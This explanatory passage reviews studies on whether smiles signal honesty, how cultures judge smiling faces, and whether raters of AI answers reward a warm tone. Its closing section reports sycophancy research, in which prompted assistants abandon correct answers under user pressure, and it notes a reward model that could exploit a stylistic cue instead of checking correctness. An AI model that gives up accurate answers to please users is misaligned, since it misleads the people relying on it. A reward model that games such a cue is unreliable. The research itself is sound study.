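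Viewers trusted convincing smiles, and those who sent money to convincing smilers did somewhat better. A smile that scored one standard deviation higher made viewers about 7% more likely to send the money and was associated with a gain of about 0.30 euros for the sender. The published version, *Honest signaling in trust interactions* (Centorrino, Djemaï and colleagues, 2015), reports a larger gain of about $1.30 over the experiment's two trials.

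This does not mean that convincing smilers were more honest. Half of the partners played for 4 euros and half for 8. Those with the larger stake had more convincing smiles, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less likely to return any money. When a partner shares a larger pot, the sender gets more euros even if the partner is no more honest, and the 2011 paper did not control for stake size when calculating the sender's gain. When Centorrino and colleagues looked at stake size and returning money separately, convincing smiles were associated with the larger stake (p = .04). The association with returning money was in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = .13), even on a more lenient one-sided test. A simpler comparison did find that partners whose clips scored above 5 for genuineness returned money more often than the rest.

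The evidence that people tried harder when the stakes were larger is also open to question. The partners recorded the first of their two clips before they knew the exact payoffs, so the size of the stakes could hardly have affected their effort in that clip. In the second clip, people playing for 8 euros may simply have been in a better mood.

### Whether faces reveal trustworthiness at all

In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) used two meta-analyses of existing studies to test the broader question of whether people can tell from a face whom to trust. In the first, how trustworthy a face looked had a correlation of 0.14 with how trustworthy the person was, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. In the second, which measured the accuracy of individual judges, the correlation was 0.27. The judges were better at detecting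 aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than honesty or willingness to repay money, the two qualities that matter most here. Foo and colleagues think this level of accuracy is unlikely to be useful in practice.

In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) found that students could not tell from strangers' faces who would repay their trust. In Zurich, 56 students played a trust game with 31 partners, deciding each time whether to send 10 Swiss francs after seeing the partner's unaltered photograph. They sent money more often to partners who looked trustworthy to them, but these partners did not return more. The students earned an average of 257 francs over the 31 rounds, compared with an expected 260 for choosing at random and 310 for never sending money. In a second study, 266 students earned money for accurately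 predicting how much each partner would return, and their predictions were unrelated to what the partners did.

Lohse and colleagues got much the same result with a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They showed 300 people photographs of earlier players, told them that half had cooperated, and asked them to guess which ones. The guesses were right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance.

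These last two studies used photographs of people with neutral expressions. They are good evidence against reading character from the shape of a face, but they did not test smiles. Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023) came a little closer to doing so in *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, which used ten games. Participants watched a short silent video of each partner, and a separate panel rated a neutral photograph of the same person. Participants cooperated more with partners who looked happy to the panel, but those partners were not more cooperative themselves.

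Moving faces may reveal more than still ones. Lohse and colleagues cite several experiments in which people detected cooperators better than chance after a brief meeting or a silent video. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, also report some success with raters from around the world. But in *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts*, observers who watched live video did about as well as chance.

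A few studies suggest that the likelihood ratio is somewhat above 1. Centorrino and colleagues describe one in which people who called themselves altruistic used the muscles around the eyes more and smiled more symmetrically than others. In another, which filmed 60 pairs of friends, people showed more Duchenne smiles when deciding how to share something than during a neutral decision. *Cooperativeness as a Personality Trait and Its Impact on Cooperative Behavior* also cites findings that cooperative people smile more. But friends sharing something have little reason to deceive each other, and the ratio probably falls when a smile can win money from a stranger.

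### Looking happy and looking trustworthy

If smiles are only modest evidence of honesty, raters may be responding to something else, such as how happy a person looks. People who look happy also tend to look trustworthy. This holds even when they aren't smiling, because some faces at rest resemble a faint smile. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Jaeger and Jones found that resemblance to emotional expressions explained 53% of the variation in how trustworthy faces looked to American raters.

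Galinsky, Erol and colleagues (2020), in *Do I trust you when you smile?*, examined whether individual raters show this overlap between perceived happiness and trustworthiness. They had 136 people in Germany and the Netherlands rate photographs of 36 men and women for each trait. Each person appeared once with a neutral expression and once with a calm one, meaning pleasant but less intense than a happy one. When the researchers averaged each photograph's ratings across participants, happiness and trustworthiness correlated at 0.87 for neutral faces and 0.77 for calm ones. Within a single participant's ratings, the correlation averaged only 0.30 for neutral faces and 0.37 for calm ones, and it varied widely between participants.

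Averaging explains much of the gap. One participant may distrust a face because it resembles a former boss, and another may like it for an equally personal reason. Averaging the ratings of 136 people cancels out these quirks and leaves only the impression the raters share. The high correlations therefore show that happy-looking faces tend to seem trustworthy to a group, but an individual rater can easily think someone looks happy without finding them trustworthy. The lower figures probably understate the overlap for individuals, because each participant rated each photograph only once on each scale, and single ratings are noisy.

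The overlap can mislead people because a happy person isn't necessarily honest. Someone about to make money from a fraud may be truly delighted. In a milder example, the partners in Toulouse with the larger stake smiled more convincingly and were less likely to give anything back.

### When a smile is a reasonable guess

Whether to act on a smile depends on what there is to lose. Trusting someone pays on average if the chance that they are honest is greater than

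loss / (loss + gain)

In the second game that Krumhuber and colleagues used, with 20p to lose and 20p to gain, the threshold for trust is 50%. If honest people smile twice as often as dishonest ones, a smile changes the decision for anyone who initially puts the chance of honesty between 33% and 50%. For someone lending a stranger £100 in the hope of £10 in interest, the threshold is 91%, and the same smile changes the decision only if they initially put the chance of repayment between 83% and 91%. If dishonest people imitate smiles as heavily as in the earlier example, that range narrows to between 90% and 91%, so the smile hardly ever affects the decision.

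Knowing how people generally behave can be more useful than studying their faces. In their first decision, 55% of partners in Toulouse chose to return one and a half times the stake, 31% the stake itself and 14% nothing. Sending money to everyone would therefore have earned an average profit of 13.5% of the stake, but the students in Lyon sent money only 37% of the time. In Zurich, partners returned an average of 6.78 francs for every 10 sent, so trusting everyone would have lost money. Smiling back at a friendly stranger who asks for directions is reasonable, because little is at stake and few people would have a reason to fake friendliness. A salesperson's smile is much poorer evidence of honesty, since the job calls for one whether or not the product is good.

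How much a smile increases trust also depends on what else people know about the person smiling. Reed, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *In smiles we trust?*, showed players a short video of a smiling or neutral partner and a written description of the partner's personality. Dolan (2020), in *A smile can increase or decrease how trustworthy you are perceived*, reports that smiles generally increased trust but could reduce it when the description suggested antisocial traits. This makes sense if people expect a manipulative person to smile mostly when there is something to gain.

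Words may also affect trust more than smiles do. In trust game experiments by Mehu (2025), in *Smiling, Trustworthiness, and Prosocial Behavior*, what people said had more influence than their smiles on how much others invested. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, studied fixed facial features rather than smiles. Players invested 42% more in people with trustworthy-looking faces when they had no other information, but only 6% more when they also knew how those people had behaved before.

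## Other explanations for the differences between countries

Corruption may help explain why smiling makes people look honest in some countries but has little effect in others, but it does not explain why German students see smiling people as more intelligent while Japanese students see them as less intelligent. Psychologists have proposed other explanations, including how predictable life in a society is, where its population came from, and which emotions its people value.

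Krys and colleagues compared several such country characteristics with their ratings from 44 cultures. The table shows how strongly four of these characteristics correlate with the honesty bonus and with the effect of a smile on rated intelligence.

| Country characteristic | Honesty bonus | Intelligence effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption rank | −0.53 | −0.23 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (GLOBE) | 0.24 | 0.63 |
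| Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Number of source countries since 1500 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

No characteristic in the table has a strong correlation with both effects, so the two judgments may vary between countries for different reasons.

### Uncertainty avoidance

Krys and colleagues' explanation is that a confident smile looks out of place where the future is uncertain. This assumes that observers judge inconsistent people to be unintelligent, and in support they cite research on whether a person's words match their nonverbal behavior. But a stranger in a photograph has said nothing for the smile to contradict, so applying that research to a mismatch between a face and a whole society is a considerable leap. The opposite prediction also sounds plausible, since someone who stays confident while others worry might look unusually capable.

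The correlation is better supported than the explanation for it. Of the 39 country characteristics that Krys and colleagues examined, only GLOBE's uncertainty avoidance had a correlation above 0.41 with the intelligence effect.

Hofstede's measure reflects how much people want certainty, while GLOBE's measure of the same name reflects how far their society already provides it. The opposite correlation with Hofstede's measure therefore does not necessarily contradict this result. The samples also differed. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity* (Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2015) reports that Hofstede studied employees of one multinational company in 50 countries, while GLOBE studied about 951 organizations that were not multinationals.

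People who already live with firm rules have less reason to long for them, which may be why the two measures have a correlation of −0.61. If that figure also holds for the countries in the smile experiment, and Hofstede's measure has no connection of its own with the intelligence effect, its correlation with that effect should be about

−0.61 × 0.63 = −0.38

The actual value of −0.30 is close to this, so the two results agree. Smiling people tend to look less intelligent where a society has few firm rules and its people want more certainty. Hofstede's correlation does not reach significance, which suggests that a society's rules predict this judgment better than its people's desire for certainty does.

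The shared name has confused even specialists. In *Cultural Variation in Social Judgments of Smiles*, Tsai, Blevins and colleagues (2018) state the GLOBE result backwards, writing that the more a culture avoids uncertainty, the less it associates smiles with intelligence.

A simpler explanation is that some cultures expect a smile to have a reason, but folklore about this is an unreliable guide to how students rated the photographs. Krys and colleagues cite a Russian proverb that smiling without a reason is a sign of stupidity, a guidebook's warning that Poles think people who smile at strangers are stupid, and a joke from the Norwegian government that Norwegians may take a smiling stranger for insane. Nothing in the photographs showed why anyone was smiling, yet of the three groups, only the Russian students rated smiling people clearly less intelligent (d = −0.28). Polish students (−0.02)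 and Norwegian students (0.05) showed almost no difference.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling raters why the person is smiling, for instance because of good news. The low ratings should rise if the missing reason caused them, but not if the problem is certainty itself.

### Migration history

Rychlowska and colleagues look for an explanation in the past 500 years of migration. Where people from many countries settled together, they often shared neither a language nor rules about showing emotion. They needed to show strangers that they meant well, and they could do so without words by smiling. Where the population stayed much the same for centuries, people could rely on established relationships and hierarchies. They had less need for friendly smiles and more use for smiles that manage rank, such as one that conveys superiority or criticism without starting an open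 conflict.

The researchers measured this history by counting the countries where the ancestors of today's population lived in 1500. The count is 83 for the United States and 63 for Canada, but 1 each for China, Japan and South Korea.

The researchers first reanalyzed a survey in which 5,340 people in 32 countries had said how openly one should show emotions in various situations. People in countries with more source countries favored showing emotions more openly (a correlation of 0.50). The researchers then asked 726 people in nine countries to rate 15 possible reasons for smiling. Some reasons concerned bonding, such as wanting to be a close friend. Others concerned hierarchy, such as feeling superior, wanting to sell something or wanting to manipulate someone. People in countries with more source countries were much less likely to endorse the hierarchy reasons (−0.82). They were also more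 likely to endorse the bonding reasons (0.65), but with only nine countries this result narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

These answers concern why people smile, not how honest smiling people look. But someone who thinks that people smile to sell things should trust a smile less, so the honesty bonus should be larger in countries with many source countries. The correlation of 0.29 in the table is in the expected direction, but Krys and colleagues had migration data for only 28 of their cultures, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. When they took migration history into account, corruption still predicted the honesty bonus and GLOBE's uncertainty avoidance still predicted the intelligence effect.

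Individual countries also fit the theory poorly. China, Greece, Japan and South Korea each have a single source country, yet their average honesty bonus is almost identical to that of the United States and Canada. Argentina received migrants from many countries, but its students gave smiling people no honesty bonus (−0.03).

Later research supports a different part of the theory, that people in countries with a history of migration smile more often. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* (Niedenthal, Rychlowska and colleagues, 2018) used nearly 149,000 Gallup interviews from 142 countries that asked, "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?" The share answering yes ranged from 42% to 89% across countries and had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of source countries. After removing the effects of national income and present-day ethnic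 diversity, migration history explained about 7% of the remaining variation.

The researchers found a similar pattern within the United States, where people in states with a larger share of foreign-born residents since 1850 reported more smiling and laughter (0.46). But the states differed little, with 76% to 86% of people answering yes.

People may remember their own smiles poorly, but Niedenthal and colleagues also describe a study that did not depend on memory. Girard and McDuff filmed 866,726 people in 31 countries watching video advertisements, and migration history was the best predictor of how much of the time they smiled. Viewers in some countries may have found the advertisements funnier. Happiness could also explain part of the Gallup result, since people in countries whose populations came from more source countries also reported more enjoyment.

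A smile is not necessarily better evidence of honesty in countries where people smile more often. Suppose 95% of honest people and 90% of dishonest people smile at first meetings. Someone who initially gives a stranger a 50% chance of being honest should raise that estimate only to 51% after seeing a smile, but lower it to 33% after seeing a neutral face. In such a society, the honesty bonus would come mostly from distrust of people who don't smile.

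Migration history may also have affected how easily raters recognized the smiles in the photographs. Niedenthal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 92 articles, which found that people around the world recognized emotions more easily in faces and voices from countries whose populations descend from migrants from many countries. The United States is one of these countries, and Krys and colleagues used American photographs, so raters everywhere probably recognized the smiles but disagreed about what a smile indicates about a person.

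### The emotions a culture values

Ideal affect is psychologists' term for the feelings people would like to have, as distinct from the feelings they do have. Tsai and colleagues argue that North Americans tend to value excitement and enthusiasm more than many East Asians do, and that people think better of a stranger whose face shows an emotion they value. Parents and publishers may pass these preferences on to children. Best-selling children's books in the United States contained more wide, toothy smiles than those in Taiwan, and preschoolers who heard a story about an excited character showed a stronger preference for excitement in a later task.

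To test the idea, Tsai and colleagues had 65 European American and 68 Hong Kong Chinese students rate computer-generated faces on five-point scales. The faces with "excited" smiles had open mouths and visible teeth, while those with "calm" smiles had closed mouths. European Americans rated the excited faces 1.16 points higher than the calm ones on extraversion, a score that combined "friendly" and "extraverted", while Hong Kong Chinese students rated them 0.49 points higher. With photographs of real people, the gaps shrank to 0.28 points for European Americans and 0.14 points for Hong Kong Chinese students.

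The results were weaker for agreeableness, which is closer to honesty than extraversion is. European Americans rated the excited computer-generated faces 0.23 points more agreeable than the calm ones, while Hong Kong Chinese students rated them 0.05 points less agreeable. This difference between the groups just missed significance (p = .051). How much students valued excitement accounted for part of the group difference in extraversion ratings, but not for the difference in agreeableness ratings.

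Both groups rated the excited computer-generated faces as less competent than the calm ones (3.01 against 3.27 on average), and culture made no significant difference. This does not rule out cultural differences in judgments of intelligence. In the 44-culture experiment, smiling had little effect on rated intelligence in either Hong Kong or the United States, so comparing these two cultures was unlikely to show a difference.

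In *Neurocultural evidence that ideal affect match promotes giving*, Park, Blevins and colleagues tested whether the emotions people value affect how they treat strangers as well as how they rate them. European Americans and Koreans played a dictator game, in which they received money and decided how much to give to someone who could not give anything back. The recipients' faces looked either excited or calm. European Americans favored the excited recipients more than Koreans did, because they found those recipients more trustworthy. Differences in how competent the recipients looked did not explain the result.

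Real loans partly fit the same pattern. Park, Genevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Culturally Valued Facial Expressions Enhance Loan Request Success*, studied Kiva, a website where people make interest-free loans to borrowers around the world. Among 13,500 borrowers, those who looked more excited in their photographs drew a larger share of their lenders from the United States and a smaller share from Taiwan. Their expressions made no significant difference to the shares from China, Hong Kong, Japan or South Korea.

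The researchers then examined photographs of borrowers supported by 658 lenders from 11 nations, one borrower per lender. The probability that the borrower had an open smile was 35% if the lender's nation valued excitement highly (one standard deviation above average) and 17% if it valued excitement little (one standard deviation below). For closed, calm smiles, the probabilities were 26% and 62%, respectively.

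Those differences are large, but the statistical model used four national characteristics to explain the choices of lenders from only 11 nations. It also produced a puzzling result that Park and colleagues could not explain. Among nations that valued excitement equally, lenders from those where people felt more excitement were less likely to support borrowers with excited smiles. The value that a nation placed on calm did not predict support for borrowers with calm smiles.

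In a final experiment, 50 European Americans and 53 Koreans decided how much of $10, or 10,000 won, to lend to each computer-generated borrower. European Americans lent more to excited borrowers than Koreans did, as the theory predicts. But across both groups, excited borrowers received less than calm ones, on average $2.93 compared with $3.86. Borrowers with wide smiles can therefore receive less money overall, even if the difference is smaller among lenders who value excitement. The participants believed that 97% of borrowers in a similar study had repaid, so they may have worried less about honesty than a real lender would.

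These experiments compared large smiles with small ones, while Krys and colleagues compared smiling faces with neutral ones. This difference may explain why the findings on Japan appear to conflict. Tsai and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people associated greater smiling with less trustworthiness, but the Japanese students in the 44-culture experiment rated smiling faces as clearly more honest (0.47). Both findings could be right if people trust a modest smile more than a neutral face, but trust a very broad smile less than a modest one.

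Ideal affect does not seem to explain the honesty bonus. Park and colleagues list scores for valuing excitement in 11 places, all of which also took part in the 44-culture experiment. Across them, the scores correlate at about 0.24 with the honesty bonus and 0.08 with the intelligence effect. Eleven places are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But Germany and South Korea have identical scores, and a smile made people look much more intelligent to German students and less intelligent to South Korean ones.

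### How much cultures agree

People from very different cultures often agree about which faces look trustworthy. Sutherland and Young describe a study that found high agreement between Americans and the Tsimane', an isolated people in Bolivia with no access to global media. British and Chinese participants also described faces similarly when they could use their own words. A project covering 11 world regions found that people's impressions had much the same structure everywhere, although it found some regional differences with one method of analysis.

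Countries can agree in this way and still differ greatly in the size of the honesty bonus. Suppose raters in one country give four faces honesty scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and raters in another give the same faces 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. If the two highest-scoring faces are the smiling ones, raters in both countries judge smiling faces more honest, but the bonus is ten times as large in the first country.

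According to Sutherland and Young, impressions of competence vary more between cultures than impressions of intentions do, perhaps because capability depends on the task at hand. The 44-culture experiment fits this pattern, since a smile significantly lowered only ratings of intelligence, never those of honesty. *Smiling across borders* adds some support by comparing people from the rater's own group with people from other groups. Smiling made both seem warmer to about the same extent, while its effect on perceived competence depended more on group membership. That makes it less likely that smiling raised honesty ratings only slightly in some countries merely because the faces looked foreign.

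*Culture-free perceptual invariant for trustworthiness* (Mo, Cristofori and colleagues, 2022) found stronger evidence for the eyes than for the mouth as a universal sign of trustworthiness. The researchers showed 40 French and 40 Chinese students pairs of images of the same face, overlaid with opposite patterns of random light and dark spots. The students chose the more trustworthy image 600 times for a European face and 600 times for an Asian one. Averaging the patterns they chose shows which parts of a face looked more trustworthy to them when lighter or darker.

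Mo and colleagues found that, averaged across all the students, the trustworthy face had a lighter mouth area. But only a darker pupil and iris mattered to both groups of students with both faces. Because so few features had a consistent effect, much of what makes a face look trustworthy seems to depend on the culture or the individual. Both faces had neutral expressions, so the experiment is not a good test of smiles.

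Individuals within one culture also differ a lot. Sutherland and Young report that differences between observers account for around half of the variation in impressions of faces and, citing a reanalysis of the 11-region data, that individuals may differ more than cultures do. So even a correct explanation of the differences between countries would predict a single rater's judgment poorly.

If these accounts apply to text as well as faces, uncertainty avoidance would predict that raters in societies with few firm rules see a friendly answer as less competent. Migration history would predict that raters in countries whose populations came from few source countries more often suspect a sales pitch. Ideal affect would predict that an excited tone appeals more to Americans than to East Asians. Research on cross-cultural agreement suggests that raters almost everywhere would see a friendly answer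 as well-intentioned, but would disagree more about how competent it seems.

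## Whether raters of AI answers reward a warm tone

Raters favor warm answers in some preference datasets and plain ones in others. Visitors to one popular website tend to vote for cheerful answers over neutral ones, while people who discussed subjects such as religion and abortion with AI models preferred a formal tone. In most of this research, the answers differed in content as well as tone. In one large experiment that varied the tone but not the content, people did not rate the friendlier answers as clearly better.

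### How researchers measure warmth in text

Warmth is harder to identify in a text than a smile is in a photograph, because no single feature makes a text warm. The simplest way to measure warmth is to count things such as emojis or polite phrases. Counting gives the same result every time, but it can't distinguish a sincere "thank you so much" from a sarcastic one.

A language model can instead read an answer and label its tone. Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for this. The labels run from "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful) through "neutral" (calm and factual) to "very negative" (angry or sarcastic). Arena instructed Gemini to judge only the assistant's style, regardless of the topic. But style and content are hard to separate completely. Arena's definition of "negative"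 includes "mildly critical", which could describe a grumpy answer or a polite one that points out a flaw in the user's plan.

Comparing two answers is often easier than labeling one. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use an AI model to mark which of two answers shows more of a trait, such as confidence or formality, and then check how often human raters chose that answer.

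Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, calculate warmth from probabilities. They use GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how probable any piece of text is. For each answer, they compare its probability after phrases such as "The friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said":

warmth score = ln(probability with warm speakers / probability with cold speakers)

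The warm speakers are a friend, a lover, a mentor and an idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. A score above zero means the text sounds more like the warm speakers than the cold ones. A related score, HumT, measures humanlike tone by comparing "he said" and "she said" with "it said". "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. Both scores use only the first 300 characters, so a friendly opening has a large effect. The two scores have a correlation of 0.45 across AI answers, so a humanlike answer is not necessarily warm.

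Four students labeled samples of text to check these scores. Their majority labels matched the scores better than chance, but the students agreed only moderately with one another about which texts were warm. So some disagreement about warmth comes from the readers, and a better formula would not remove it.

Researchers can also ask users to rate an assistant's manner. Sun and Wang had participants rate how well six words, including "warm", "friendly" and "polite", described a chatbot. Such ratings capture what people notice, but an answer's content can affect them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of an assistant to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Participants still rated it less respectful than the other versions. They may have taken disagreement for disrespect. If so, ratings of an assistant's manner partly measure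 whether it agreed with the rater.

### Votes for cheerful answers on Arena

Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also connects raters' choices to scores in a reward model. On Arena, each score belongs to a model instead of to a single answer. A model can earn a high score by giving better answers or by writing in a style that voters like. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separate the two by adding a term for style:

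P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + g × s)))

Here r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two models, s is the difference in style between their answers, and g is how much that style helps. The calculation can separate strength from style because each model's style varies from answer to answer. If models win more often when their answers are cheerful, g is higher. If a model wins just as often with neutral answers, the calculation attributes its wins to its strength.

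Li and colleagues first adjusted the ranking for length and formatting. They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

In 2025, Arena added tone labels from Gemini and emoji counts to this method. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Findeis and colleagues note that the experimental Llama model had already raised concerns because of its long answers full of emojis. The ranking changes can't be attributed to tone alone, because the new analysis also adjusted for length and formatting.

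Arena also calculated how often an answer with one tone beat an answer with another.

| Tone of the answer | Tone of its rival | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |

The win rates in the first two rows may not show that voters reward warmth, because they seem to be simple counts that do not adjust for which models wrote the answers. If the very positive answers came from models whose Bradley–Terry scores were 0.58 higher on average, they would win 64% of the time even if voters ignored tone.

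The success of very negative answers is more surprising. Arena attributes it to people who ask for negativity, for example by writing "Roast me", and reward models that comply. Mildly negative answers did worst, losing to very negative, neutral and positive ones. Voters may therefore like expressive answers that suit the request, rather than friendliness itself. Some mildly negative answers may also have lost because they contained honest criticism that users did not enjoy.

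Arena repeated the calculation without the formatting features, and a positive tone still had a strong effect. This check does not rule out an effect of formatting, because the answers still contained it. If headings and lists tend to accompany a positive tone, their effect can be wrongly attributed to tone. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also be better ones.

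### Searching preference data for what raters like

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) had a computer find how paired answers differed, then checked which differences predicted the raters' choices. They did not decide in advance to look for warmth.

The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four features from a fixed set of 32. The features had no names, so GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the answers differed. A smaller model tested each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that did not fit. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's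 chance of being preferred when the two answers were equally long.

Although these features are simple, they predicted raters' choices fairly well, achieving about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs where raters had explained their choices, at least one of the active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

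The table shows the features most relevant to warmth. In the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets, people discussed their values with AI models. The Reddit data consist of votes on comments that people wrote, so they show what readers like in advice from other people.

| Data | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
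| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |

These effects are smaller than they may appear, because Movva and colleagues compare an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature with its chance when its rival has it. A 12-point change therefore means that the optimistic answer wins roughly 56% of the time and the other answer 44%.

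The results for optimism and encouragement come closest to showing that raters reward warmth at the expense of substance, since the answers they favored leave out something useful. But the evidence is ambiguous, because an anecdote about how someone dealt with the same problem can be more helpful than a list of instructions. In Community Alignment, raters also preferred practical steps more strongly than optimism, so they wanted more than cheering up.

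Each collection had its own set of features, so Movva and colleagues also tested a common list. They had an AI model judge 10,000 random pairs from each collection for traits such as an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis. Arena voters and Reddit users strongly favored this tone. PRISM's raters tended to reject it, and it had a larger effect on their choices than any other trait on the list. The two groups may have different tastes, but they were also discussing different subjects. PRISM's researchers encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke or an emoji could seem out of place.

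The two datasets also differed on criticism. Reddit users favored comments that were critical and stressed harmful consequences, while Community Alignment raters disliked such answers. A developer who combined the datasets would train a reward model on conflicting preferences.

The analysis also suggests that a dislike of refusals may explain part of the apparent reward for a positive tone on Arena. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate there by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature, and refusals seldom sound enthusiastic.

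Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, because correctness might dominate raters' choices on them and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore cannot show whether raters would choose a friendly wrong answer over a plain correct one. They also caution that a feature may correlate with raters' choices without causing them. This distinction matters less for training, because a reward model can learn to score a feature highly even if raters chose the answers for some other reason.

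### How much tone matters beside other features

Findeis and colleagues compare tone with other traits using a measure they call strength. It is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, multiplied by how far raters' agreement with the trait exceeds chance. Suppose one answer is friendlier in half of all pairs, and raters choose the friendlier answer in 60% of those pairs. Chance would give 50%, so 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

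In general Arena data, raters most strongly favored structured formatting (0.17), greater length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confident statements (0.10). A friendly tone was not among these five traits. The correctness figure reflects apparent accuracy, because an AI model judged which answer was more correct. In MultiPref, another dataset, both expert and non-expert raters slightly favored more formal language, with strengths between 0.10 and 0.13.

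These results are compatible with a 64% win rate for very positive answers over neutral ones. If only one pair in ten compared a very positive answer with a neutral one, the strength would be 0.1 × (0.64 − 0.36), or about 0.03. Raters can therefore have a clear preference when two answers differ sharply in tone, even if that preference explains few of the choices in the whole collection.

### Evidence that raters prefer plainer answers

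Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky report nearly the opposite of what Arena found. They applied their scores to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preference data, including PRISM, Reddit and early votes from Arena. The answers people chose were on average less humanlike and less warm than the ones they rejected. The difference was largest in PRISM, where chosen answers were about 4% less humanlike. For greetings, the chosen answers were 3% more humanlike, but this difference was not statistically significant.

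The preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. In the Arena data, people chose less humanlike answers on every topic, even though answers about life advice were more humanlike overall than answers about programming.

Two other differences between the answers could explain these results. Humanlike texts tended to be shorter, and the researchers compared answers to the same request without adjusting for length. If raters like long answers, the humanlike ones will lose more often whatever their tone. The chatty answers may also have come from weaker models. In one example from Arena, the rejected answer opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!" and comes from LLaMA-13B, a small early model. The chosen answer comes from Anthropic's Claude and goes straight to the solution. A rater could easily prefer Claude's answer without minding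 the other's friendly opening.

Style can also be closely tied to correctness in test data. In a set of mathematics problems that developers use to test reward models, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A reward model could do well on this test by giving lower scores to answers that contain "I", without checking any mathematics.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less humanlike and asked people to compare its answers with the original model's on 500 requests. Three people judged each pair. The majority preferred the less humanlike answer for 40% of requests and the original for 36%, with no clear preference for the rest. The margin of error on that 4-point gap is nearly 8 points, so the result is consistent with a mild preference for either style.

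The raters' comments help explain the near tie. Some chose the original because it was "friendly" or "personable", while others found it "too friendly". Several liked the new version for getting to the point. One objected to an AI implying it was sorry, since it does not feel things. Raters can disagree about whether the same apology is considerate or fake, so an average near zero can hide strong preferences in both directions.

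The raters behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, an early collection of about 169,000 pairs of answers that many researchers still use, showed hardly any preference for or against a warm tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports a correlation of 0.017 between an answer's sentiment and whether raters chose it, and of −0.007 for the number of polite phrases. If half of all answers were positive and half negative, the first correlation would mean that about 50.9% of chosen answers were positive, compared with 49.1% of rejected ones. Joy and love were slightly more common in the chosen answers, and anger in the rejected ones.

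This analysis probably understates the effect of tone. The average "response" was nearly 1,000 characters long, which suggests that the researchers scored whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply, so most of the scored text would be the same in both. Many of the requests also concern harmful behavior, where raters have more serious things to consider than politeness.

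### Agreement is not the same as friendliness

Some research that people cite as evidence of flattery is about agreement. Naveed and Fain cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) as evidence that raters can favor answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. The paper dates from when the technology was much less advanced.

Naveed and Fain used three of its tests on a newer model. One checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Another checks whether it stands by its answer when the user asks if it is sure. The third checks whether the verdict in a model's feedback on a piece of work changes when users say they wrote the work or like it. All three measure changes in what a model says. Even the feedback test, which comes closest to measuring friendliness, measures whether praise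 depends on the user's feelings, and a model could pass it in a very warm tone.

Naveed and Fain's own experiments show that people still respond to agreement. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as four versions of an assistant. The baseline had no special instructions, the "objective" version put accuracy first, the mildly sycophantic version was supportive but could still criticize, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of the truth. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

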